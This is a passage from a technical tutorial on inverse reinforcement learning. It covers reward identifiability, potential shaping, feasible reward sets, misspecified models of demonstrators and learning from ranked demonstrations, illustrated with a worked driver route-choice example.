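Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) also work with action values in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but replace sampling with optimisation. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and an uncertainty for each action value, and how the values vary together. Training makes the demonstrated actions likely while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The method treats the uncertainties as Gaussian and approximates the maximum over action values, since the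 maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian.

They compared it on 100 random 8 × 8 grids with ValueWalk, the reference method, and with AVRIL, an earlier variational method that estimates only a single value for each action. They gave each method five demonstrations of five steps each.

| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return (0 = random, 100 = optimal) |
|---|---|---|
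| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time, so AVRIL was badly overconfident. QVIRL's intervals were at least as well calibrated as ValueWalk's, and it also worked on problems too large for sampling. QVIRL scored 19.7 when learning from the raw pixels of the video game Pong, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that does not produce a posterior, and 19.1 for cloning. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740 and cloning 597. QVIRL therefore provided a posterior with little loss in performance, but it did not outscore IQ-Learn in either game.

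Its advantage is clearer when the learner can ask for more demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues used the posterior to choose the demonstrator's starting states. On the grids, QVIRL learned almost as much from each request as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests. In a lunar landing simulator, choosing starting states based on QVIRL's uncertainty led to substantially better policies than choosing them at random.

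## Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and what narrows them

After five trips, the varying driver's weights are uncertain, and more trips would narrow them down. But some uncertainty about a reward would remain even with unlimited data. A reward is identifiable if unlimited behavioural data would determine it, up to a stated class of harmless changes. Without further assumptions, a demonstrator's reward is not identifiable. Fitting methods therefore use a tie-breaking rule, such as the largest margin or the highest entropy, to choose a single reward, but the rule adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wants.

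### Four sources of ambiguity

The simplest source of ambiguity is a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, which no record of an optimal demonstrator can rule out. Demonstrations from a soft-optimal demonstrator carry more information about the reward. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) points out that a constant reward cannot explain all behaviour under the maximum entropy model. Under that model, a driver with zero weights would take each of the three routes on a third of days, but the varying driver does not.

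Adding a constant to the reward at every step of a process that never ends raises the value of every policy equally, so their ranking stays the same. The constant does matter in the road network, where SABG uses three roads and the other routes use two, so a bonus of 1 per road would make SABG more attractive.

The scale of a reward is also arbitrary, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the noise σ, so behaviour determines only the ratio between the two. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards attached to states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. They suggest shifting and rescaling each reward so that its lowest value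 is 0 and its highest is 1, which makes all such copies identical.

Potential shaping, the third source, moves reward from one step of a trajectory to another without changing which trajectories are better.

Finally, the behaviour may be too sparse to tell two rewards apart. The five-day log contains no trip by SBG, and the steady driver's log contains only SABG, which is the best route for anyone who values ten minutes at between $1 and $2.

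More data resolves only the ambiguity that comes from limited demonstrations. Extra trips correct chance patterns in a five-day log of a driver's routes, but if the driver always takes the same route, more trips add information only when travel times or tolls change. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity from uninformative behaviour experimental. They call the ambiguity from adding a constant to the reward or changing its units representational, because no experiment can remove it. Potential shaping shares features of both, since no amount of data from one environment can remove the ambiguity it causes, but a change in the dynamics can.

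### Potential shaping

The idea comes from reward design. Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, for instance for every step towards a goal. An agent that earns a bonus for approaching the goal and pays nothing for retreating may do better by going round in circles than by arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

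R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra terms along a trajectory, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. The sum telescopes to −Φ(s₀) if the trajectory ends in a state with zero potential or if discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy does not change.

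For example, suppose Φ(A) = 5 and all other potentials are zero. The road from S to A earns 5 more, and both roads out of A earn 5 less. These changes cancel on any route through A, so a driver with the new reward drives exactly like one with the original.

The same holds for soft-optimal demonstrators, because shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), and their choice probabilities depend only on the differences between action values.

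Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping can make the agent's policy suboptimal, unless one assumes more about the dynamics. Because potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a designer can use it freely, and for the same reason an observer cannot tell whether the demonstrator's own reward contains any.

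### Every reward that fits, and the emptiest one

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy. Suppose the observer knows the policy π exactly and every action has some probability. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its values:

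R(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The formula comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equations. The harder half of the proof is showing that the chosen numbers are the values under this reward. This step requires a discount factor below 1 or a task that ends. Any two rewards in the set differ by potential shaping.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The road network has five rewards and two independent probabilities, one at S and one at A, so the values of S, A and B remain undetermined.

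Setting v to zero everywhere gives the log-policy reward, the one that makes cloning equivalent to IRL. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator because it only restates the choice frequencies. With v at zero, future states don't affect the choice, so this reward describes a driver who takes the road towards A because the road itself is pleasant.

The table compares it with the reward from the fitted weights and with a third reward that has v(S) = ln 5, v(A) = ln 4 and v(B) = 0. All three produce the varying driver's 20/60/20 split.

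| Road | Fitted weights | Log-policy reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | −3.30 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 | 0 |
| S to B | −9.89 | ln 0.2 = −1.61 | 0 |
| A to G | −9.89 | ln 0.25 = −1.39 | 0 |
| A to B | −5.49 | ln 0.75 = −0.29 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| B to G | −3.30 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a diversion makes the road towards A end at B, with its time and toll unchanged. Both roads out of S now lead to B, so the choice depends only on the rewards for the two roads. The road towards A takes ten minutes and the other takes thirty. With the fitted weights, the difference in reward is 2 × 3 ln 3 = 6 ln 3, so the predicted odds of the driver choosing the road towards A are 3⁶ = 729 to 1. With the log-policy reward, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, so the odds are 4 to 1. With the third reward, the odds are even.

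The predictions diverge because the shaping terms no longer cancel. The log-policy reward for the road towards A includes V(A), the value of being at A under the fitted weights, but the trip now continues from B, which leaves V(A) − V(B) uncancelled. This difference is about −5.2, so it reduces the road's advantage from 6.6 to 1.4, or ln 4, which gives the same 4 to 1 odds as cloning.

If the reward can also depend on where an action leads, the effect of the diversion is even harder to predict. Before the diversion, no one took the road towards A and arrived at B, so the old log doesn't constrain the reward for doing so.

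### How the model of the demonstrator changes the ambiguity

How many rewards fit the same demonstrations depends on how the observer thinks rewards turn into actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterise this ambiguity for three behavioural models. They use "Boltzmann-rational" only for the model used in Bayesian IRL, where the demonstrator does not anticipate later errors.

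| Model of the demonstrator | Fixed by unlimited behaviour in one environment | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Which actions are best in each state | The value of each state, and how far every other action falls short |
| Boltzmann-rational, in their sense | The gaps between ordinary action values, in units of the noise | The value of each state |
| Soft-optimal (maximum causal entropy) | The gaps between soft action values, in units of the noise | The value of each state |

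Being free to choose any value for each state is equivalent to being free to apply any potential shaping. In all three models, even more rewards fit the demonstrations when the reward can depend on the next state, because only its average over the possible next states affects behaviour.

An optimal demonstrator reveals the least about the reward. From the steady driver's log, an observer can learn that the direct road from A to G is no better than going through B, but not how much worse it is, if at all. A noisy driver, who sometimes takes worse roads, makes such gaps measurable by taking a slightly worse road more often than a much worse one. But if the observer's model of the noise is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too.

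### What linear features rule out

Most IRL methods consider only rewards that are linear in known features. In the road network, this rules out the log-policy reward, because no pair of weights on time and tolls produces it. The roads from S to A and from B to G both take ten minutes and have no toll, so any linear reward is the same for both, but the log-policy reward is −0.22 for one and 0 for the other. The third reward is also ruled out. It is 0 for four roads that take between ten and thirty minutes, which is possible only if both weights are zero, but then the reward for the road from A to B would be 0 instead of 1.10.

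In the example, this restriction rules out all potential shaping, but that result depends on the three routes' totals. Subtracting the totals of SABG, (3, 1), from those of the other two routes leaves (−1, 2) and (1, −1). These are not multiples of each other, so the log gives two independent equations for the two weights. If the toll from A to B were $1.50, the differences would be (−1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), and every ten minutes saved would cost $1.50 on any route. Adding 3 to w₁ and 2 to w₂ would then lower every route's total by 12, and no number of trips could reveal the change. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the fitting objective has zero curvature in such a direction, so their bound on the error in the weights does not limit the error in that direction.

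Linear features do not remove the other ambiguities. The steady driver's choices fit any value of ten minutes from $1 to $2, and any overall scale of the reward. The varying driver's choices determine both weights, but only in units of the noise, as 3.30σ and 2.20σ. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 doubles both weights but leaves their ratio at $1.50, which is a good reason to report the value of time in dollars instead of the raw weights.

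All this holds only if the features are right. Suppose the road from A to B passes a bakery that the driver likes, which adds an unknown bonus b to SABG. With σ = 1, the choice frequencies give

2w₂ − w₁ + b = ln 3 and w₁ − w₂ + b = ln 3

There are now three unknowns and two equations, and the solutions are w₁ = 3(ln 3 − b) and w₂ = 2(ln 3 − b). The value of ten minutes is still $1.50 for any b below ln 3, but the forecast for roadworks that add twenty minutes between A and B depends heavily on b. With no bonus, SABG gets one trip in 487. If b is half of ln 3, it gets one in 19. If b equals ln 3, the driver doesn't care about time or tolls, and SABG still gets 60% of trips.

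The location of the missing feature matters too. If the driver instead likes the view on the road from B to G, a bonus of ln 3 for that road gives weights of (2 ln 3, ln 3), and ten minutes are worth $2. An observer who left out the view would estimate $1.50 and still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

### Observing the demonstrator in another environment

Potential shaping can't be detected under a single set of dynamics, so one remedy is to observe the same demonstrator under different dynamics. If the observer also has a log from the weeks of the diversion, when both roads out of S lead to B, the choice frequencies give the difference between the two roads' own rewards, 6.6. In the original log, the difference including future value was ln 4. Subtracting one from the other gives V(A) − V(B), one of the three quantities that were still undetermined. A diversion that sends the road from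 A to G to B instead would determine V(B) in the same way.

No diversion can reveal the value of S unless a road leads back there. No one can detect the same amount added to both roads out of S, but as long as every trip starts at S, the addition doesn't change which route is best.

Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Two demonstrators have the same reward and are soft-optimal, but they differ in dynamics or discount factor. The first policy determines the reward up to one set of state values, and the second determines it up to another. Both formulas must give the same reward, which yields one linear equation for each state and action, in two unknowns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the two environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. This means that the equation

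w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

can hold for every state and action only if w or w̃ is the same in all states. A difference in discount factor can be enough, because a more patient demonstrator gives more weight to what comes later, and comparing the two separates immediate rewards from future ones.

This condition is awkward to check, so *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. For each action, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ are the transition matrices for that action in the two environments. It then stacks these blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number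 of states and the 1 is subtracted because the constant remains undetermined.

The test extends to three or more demonstrators and to rewards that are linear in d independent features. In the linear case, the observer adds the feature matrix to the stack, and the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1. If no combination of the features equals a constant, a rank of 2|S| + d lets the observer recover the reward exactly, rather than only up to an unknown constant.

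The rank test can mislead when the dynamics are estimated, because small errors in the transition probabilities can raise the rank of a matrix whose true rank is too low. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a condition for approximate matrices. Cao and colleagues also warn that even when the equations have a unique solution, they may be so nearly dependent that small errors in the observed policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

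An environment that is very informative in theory may also be uninformative in practice. During the diversion, the fitted weights predict that one trip in 730 will take the slower road, so there is an 87% chance that none of 100 trips would use it. The observer would then conclude only that the difference in reward is large. Estimating that difference would take far fewer trips if the diversion left the two roads closer in reward.

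Rolland and colleagues also prove that the full reward cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of everything else. A driver may hate rain, but rain lowers the reward of every route by the same amount, so the driver's choices do not show it. This hardly matters for predicting routes, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to know how happy the driver is.

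### Deadlines, chosen experiments and known rewards

A known deadline can narrow the possible rewards without a second environment. Just before the end of a task of fixed length, the future hardly matters, so a demonstrator's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards. Earlier choices also reflect the rewards expected later. If the reward function does not change over time, comparing early and late choices can separate immediate rewards from future ones.

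Kim and colleagues studied when an observer can recover the reward from soft-optimal demonstrations, given deterministic dynamics and a known horizon. They call a reward weakly identifiable if the observer can recover the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant shared by all trajectories from the same start. They call it strongly identifiable if the observer can recover the reward for each state and action, up to one constant. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, the reward is always weakly identifiable. This is why we can infer from the log that SABG's total reward is ln 3 higher than that of each other route, even though we can't infer the reward for any single road.

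Kim and colleagues test for strong identifiability using a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the second can follow the first. If every node can reach every other, the reward is strongly identifiable for a long enough horizon exactly when the lengths of the graph's loops have no common factor above 1. A program can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows.

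A demonstrator's environment can hide its preferences. If a mouse in a maze laid out like a chessboard has to move to an adjacent square at every step, it alternates between black and white, so any two runs of the same length from the same square visit the same number of each. A preference for black squares would therefore never affect its choices. But if the mouse may also stay put, it can linger on black squares and reveal the preference. Kim and colleagues therefore advise designing mazes that let the mouse stay where it is. Their results don't cover random dynamics, apart from an example in which the random movements hide the reward completely. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random dynamics, under the condition that the available actions give the demonstrator enough control over the next state.

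Amin and Singh assume that the demonstrator is optimal and let the observer choose the environments. Each observed policy adds linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy, the same ones that Ng and Russell used, so each new experiment can shrink the set of possible rewards. If the observer can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions, a small, logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover the reward to any desired precision, up to shift and scale. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step comes close to the best possible plan.

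The steady driver example shows where the logarithm comes from, with tolls in place of dynamics. If the observer sets the toll from A to B at $1.50, a driver who values ten minutes at more than $1.50 switches to SAG, and one who values them at less switches to SBG. Either choice halves the range of $1 to $2, and another well-chosen toll halves it again. Seven experiments bring the range below one cent. More trips at the old toll would not narrow it at all.

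Economists usually can't experiment on car buyers, so they often assume that they know part of the reward. Rawat and Rust explain that if economists know the dynamics, the discount factor, and the reward of one "anchor action" in each state, they can calculate all the other rewards from the choice probabilities. The anchor action's reward fixes the one number per state that the choice probabilities leave undetermined.

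A good anchor has a reward that the analyst knows. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the option to stop reading, which earns the reader nothing from then on. A convenient but false anchor still fits the log perfectly. For instance, setting the rewards for S to B, A to G and B to G to zero gives the third reward in the table, which predicted an even split after the diversion. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous" for this reason.

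### Working with the whole feasible set

Without a second environment or a credible anchor, the observer can keep the whole feasible reward set, meaning all the reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal or soft-optimal. For the steady driver, with linear features and tolls in dollars, this set covers values of ten minutes from $1 to $2.

A large feasible set may be acceptable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much ambiguity about the reward a data source leaves with how much an application can tolerate. The ambiguity does no harm if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the application. The three rewards in the table are interchangeable for someone who wants a car to reproduce the varying driver's habits on the same roads, but not for someone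 who wants to explain those habits.

The three rewards also give the same predictions under some new conditions. If the road from A to B closes, all three predict an even split between SAG and SBG, because each remaining road leads where it did before and the shaping terms still cancel. Even the log-policy reward does better here than the clone, because a planner can combine it with the new map. The predictions also match for any change whose size in reward units is known. Suppose twenty extra minutes between A and B lower the driver's reward by 6.6. With 6.6 subtracted from that road's reward, all three predict that the driver will use it on one trip in 487. The predictions differ when a road leads somewhere new. They would generally differ after a change in the driver's patience too, because the shaping terms contain the discount factor.

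Economists have studied the same question. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that some predictions about new policies are identifiable even when the reward is not. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward that fits two demonstrators produces an optimal policy in a third environment, again without identifying the reward.

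Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test of Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or no, and is hard to apply except in simple cases. Two rewards may lead to different routes that differ in value by a few cents. They propose measuring the damage. Let L(r, x) be the loss from choosing x if the true reward is r, and choose the x with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set:

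minimum over x of maximum over feasible r of L(r, x)

Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the application.

Suppose a car has to drive for the steady driver after the toll from A to B rises to $1.25. The table gives each route's loss per trip, compared with the best route, at the two ends of the feasible range. Each route's loss is largest at one of these ends.

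| Route | Loss if ten minutes are worth $1 | Loss if ten minutes are worth $2 |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | $1.00 | $0 |
| SABG | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| SBG | $0 | $1.00 |

The robust choice is SABG, which can cost the driver at most 25 cents. A car that planned with the $1 from Ng and Russell's linear program would take SBG, which might cost the driver a dollar per trip. If a 25-cent loss is tolerable, the reward doesn't need to be identified any further.

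In other cases the data are too weak for a precise forecast. For the varying driver who may like the bakery, with a bonus anywhere from zero to ln 3, the share of trips via SABG after the roadworks lies between 0.2% and 60%. The safest single forecast, about 30%, could be wrong by 30 percentage points, so it would be more honest to report the range.

The feasible set also makes it simple to combine different kinds of evidence, since we keep only the rewards that fit all of it. Suppose the steady driver says they would take SAG rather than SBG if the road from A to B were closed. They would say this only if ten minutes were worth at least $1.50 to them, so the answer halves the range of possible values. The best estimate becomes $1.75, and the largest possible error falls from 50 cents to 25.

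Bayesian IRL is an alternative if the observer can justify a prior. But when two rewards predict identical behaviour, they have the same likelihood, so the data never change the rewards' relative probability. The posterior can look narrow across such rewards only because the prior was narrow. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no prior.

### Steps for a practitioner

1. Write down what the reward is for before fitting it. If it will only drive a policy under the same dynamics, shaping is harmless and matching the behaviour is enough. If roads may lead somewhere new, or someone will read the weights as preferences, shaping matters.
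2. Check the features. Compute the feature totals for the routes or policies the demonstrator could have chosen, subtract one route's totals from the rest, and find the rank. If it is lower than the number of weights, some combination of weights has no effect on behaviour. Report only the combinations that do, or find data in which the features vary separately.
3. Compute a range for the quantity of interest. For an optimal demonstrator and linear features, fix the scale first, for instance by setting the weight on a dollar to 1. Two linear programs then give the lowest and highest values of any other weight. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, add the features that might be missing, such as the bakery, and see which predictions change while the fit stays the same.
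4. If the range is too wide, look for data on which the remaining rewards disagree. This may be a period with other tolls, a second city or a demonstrator with a different time horizon. Run Rolland and colleagues' rank test on the candidate environments before paying for the data, and check that the options would be close enough for the demonstrator to use more than one. A few direct questions about routes the demonstrator did not take may be cheaper.
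5. Use an anchor only if there is independent evidence for its reward. Refit with other plausible values and drop any prediction that changes too much.
6. If the range is still wide, choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss and state how large that loss could be.

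## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The methods for fitting and narrowing a reward all assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into choices, either by always taking the best action or by taking better actions more often. People depart from both models in systematic ways. They act from habit, underestimate how long things take and give in to temptations they meant to resist. IRL then fits the reward to these errors as if they reflected what people wanted.

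### A toll paid out of habit

Suppose a driver has the same preferences as the varying driver, so ten minutes are worth $1.50 to them. On half of all days they take SAG out of habit, having learned the route before it had a toll. On the other days they choose as the varying driver does. In their log, they take SAG on 60% of days, SABG on 30% and SBG on 10%.

Maximum entropy IRL solves the same two equations as before, with the new frequencies:

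2w₂ − w₁ = ln(0.3/0.6) and w₁ − w₂ = ln(0.3/0.1)

The solution is w = (1.50, 0.41), which values ten minutes at $3.71. The habit now looks like a strong dislike of delay. A car that plans with these weights takes SAG every day. At the driver's real value of time, SAG costs 50 cents a trip more than SABG and 15 cents more than the driver's own mix of routes.

The observer can't detect the error from the log, because the fitted model reproduces the 60/30/10 split exactly. More trips would only make the observer more confident in $3.71. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a model can accurately predict what people do and still be wrong about their values.

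The observer could add the habit to the model, so that the driver takes SAG automatically with probability h and is otherwise soft-optimal. That makes three unknowns for two equations, so many combinations of values fit the log perfectly. In these combinations, ten minutes are worth $2 if h is 0.3 and $1.50 if h is 0.5, and their value approaches $1 as h approaches 0.6.

A higher toll from A to G would help distinguish the two models, but it would not settle whether the driver has a habit. At $10, the model with h = 0.5 predicts that the driver would still take SAG on half of all days, while the model without a habit predicts 8%. If the driver did take SAG on half of all days, the observer could still explain it without a habit. Perhaps on those days the driver wants to see the view from that road and would pay $10 for it. This explanation and the habit predict the same trips at any toll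 we are likely to try.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this problem is general. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function R into behaviour, including all biases and errors. Given R, a planner p returns a policy p(R). They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π in every situation, so no further observation could help. The task is to find the pair (p, R) that produced π.

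The first step is to show that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. A planner that returns the person's policy π whatever reward it receives is compatible with every R. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that for any policy a machine follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which the policy's loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

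The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Running p on R produces π, so π can't be much more complex than any pair that produces it. Once we have π, a few more lines of code are enough to build any of these pairs:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere
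- a planner that looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest reward, with a reward of 1 for each action in π and 0 for all others
- a planner that looks one step ahead and takes the action with the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for each action in π and 0 for all others

All three pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. For the steady driver, the first pair describes someone who has no preferences and takes SABG anyway. The second describes someone who enjoys each road on that route for its own sake, and the third describes someone who hates those roads and always does what they hate.

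A similar construction works on the true pair of planner p and reward R. The planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R. A driver who dislikes delay and chooses fairly well is about as simple to describe as one who loves delay and chooses very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the three above. Such a pair would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore include judgements that π does not determine.

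This last claim is a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. If a planner and a reward produce someone's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour may work by running them. The true pair would then be about as simple as the three degenerate ones, but so would the reversed pair. Complexity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, so a difference of a few lines can't be trusted to pick the right reward. The main conclusion therefore holds even if the conjecture is false.

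The argument is weaker if the observer is willing to make assumptions about people. We judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These can't come from observed behaviour alone, but they may be modest. For example, we can rule out the driver who loves delay and avoids it just by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

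Other evidence can help too, as Armstrong and Mindermann show with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, her opponent Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two motives are opposites but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which calculation she made. With a human, we would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

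### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a few such assumptions would let a program learn both the planner and the reward. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and also either that the observer knows the true reward in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

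The tasks were random 14 × 14 mazes with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six of the twelve simulated demonstrators chose without noise: an optimal one, two that overvalued immediate rewards, one that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that misjudged the chance of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network designed to imitate planning served as the planner. When the training rewards were known, the team trained the network on 7,000 of a demonstrator's policies and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

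The score for an inferred reward is the true reward earned by planning optimally with it, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column shows results for an exact planning algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is near-optimal.

| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
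| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Overvalues the present, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. Joint training scored only 2.6% when the planner wasn't initialized to be near-optimal, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's point that a reward can't be distinguished from its opposite without an assumption about the planner.

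Shah and colleagues nevertheless call the findings mixed, because the network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm and this outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their data support that for the six demonstrators without noise. The exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on all of them, though five were biased. Biases lowered its scores only a little in these mazes, probably because a biased demonstrator often still ended up at the best square and so revealed that square's location. Noise lowered them far more. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people's biases are as harmless or as easy to learn.

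### How large an error the standard models tolerate

If no model of people is exactly right, it matters how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define this kind of robustness precisely. Let f be the observer's model of how the demonstrator chooses, and g the way the demonstrator really chooses. The model f is ε-robust to g if every reward inferred from g's behaviour using f is within ε of the true one. The same bound must hold when the demonstrator chooses as f describes, and g must never produce behaviour that is impossible under f.

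One measure of the distance between two reward functions is unaffected by potential shaping and scale. It is 0 when the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they are exact opposites.

The strictest requirement is that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one be zero. In their longer treatment of the subject, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models still meet this requirement if the demonstrator is noisier or less noisy than assumed, but not if the demonstrator departs from the model in any other way. The optimality model tolerates no departure, because many different rewards share an optimal policy even when the model is right.

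An observer who needs only the best route can accept larger errors. Under the soft-optimal model, the route the driver takes most often has the highest inferred reward. If the driver follows habit on 20% of days, the inferred value of ten minutes rises from $1.50 to $1.79, but SABG is still the most common route and the car still chooses it. If the driver follows habit on more than two days in seven, SAG becomes the most common route and the car chooses that instead.

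Skalse and Abate show that however small the observer's error in the discount factor, some inferred rewards that fit the behaviour perfectly can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true reward. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.99. Adding 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change behaviour under the observer's model. Under the true discount factor, it amounts to harmless shaping plus an extra −0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the inferred reward contains a spurious penalty of 10 for going there, and the penalty grows without limit as Φ increases. An equally small error in the dynamics can have a similar effect.

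These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and requiring the reward to be linear in the features excludes most of those functions. In the road network, an observer who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 1 gets w = (2.07, 1.48) for the varying driver, and so estimates that the driver values ten minutes at $1.40 instead of $1.50. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can cause large errors, but they note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. A slightly wrong model therefore doesn't always lead to a badly wrong reward, but there is no general guarantee that it won't.

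### Rankings and failures

One remedy is to model a particular bias, as with the habit above, but there is a risk of choosing the wrong one. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

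Another remedy is to estimate a separate noise level for each demonstrator, so that careful people count for more than careless ones. This helps when people differ in how consistently they choose, but it can't correct the habitual driver's log, because a noise level describes only how often someone errs, and this driver's errors all favour the same route.

A third approach asks someone to judge the demonstrations. In April 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give better trajectories a higher total reward r̂, using this model of a comparison:

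P(τ₂ is better than τ₁) = exp(r̂(τ₂)) / (exp(r̂(τ₁)) + exp(r̂(τ₂)))

T-REX learns a reward function from many short excerpts of each pair of demonstrations, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores highly on it. T-REX does not assume any demonstration is good, so it can infer what behavior would be better than all of them.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they gave it 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents and ranked the demonstrations by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four.

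| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

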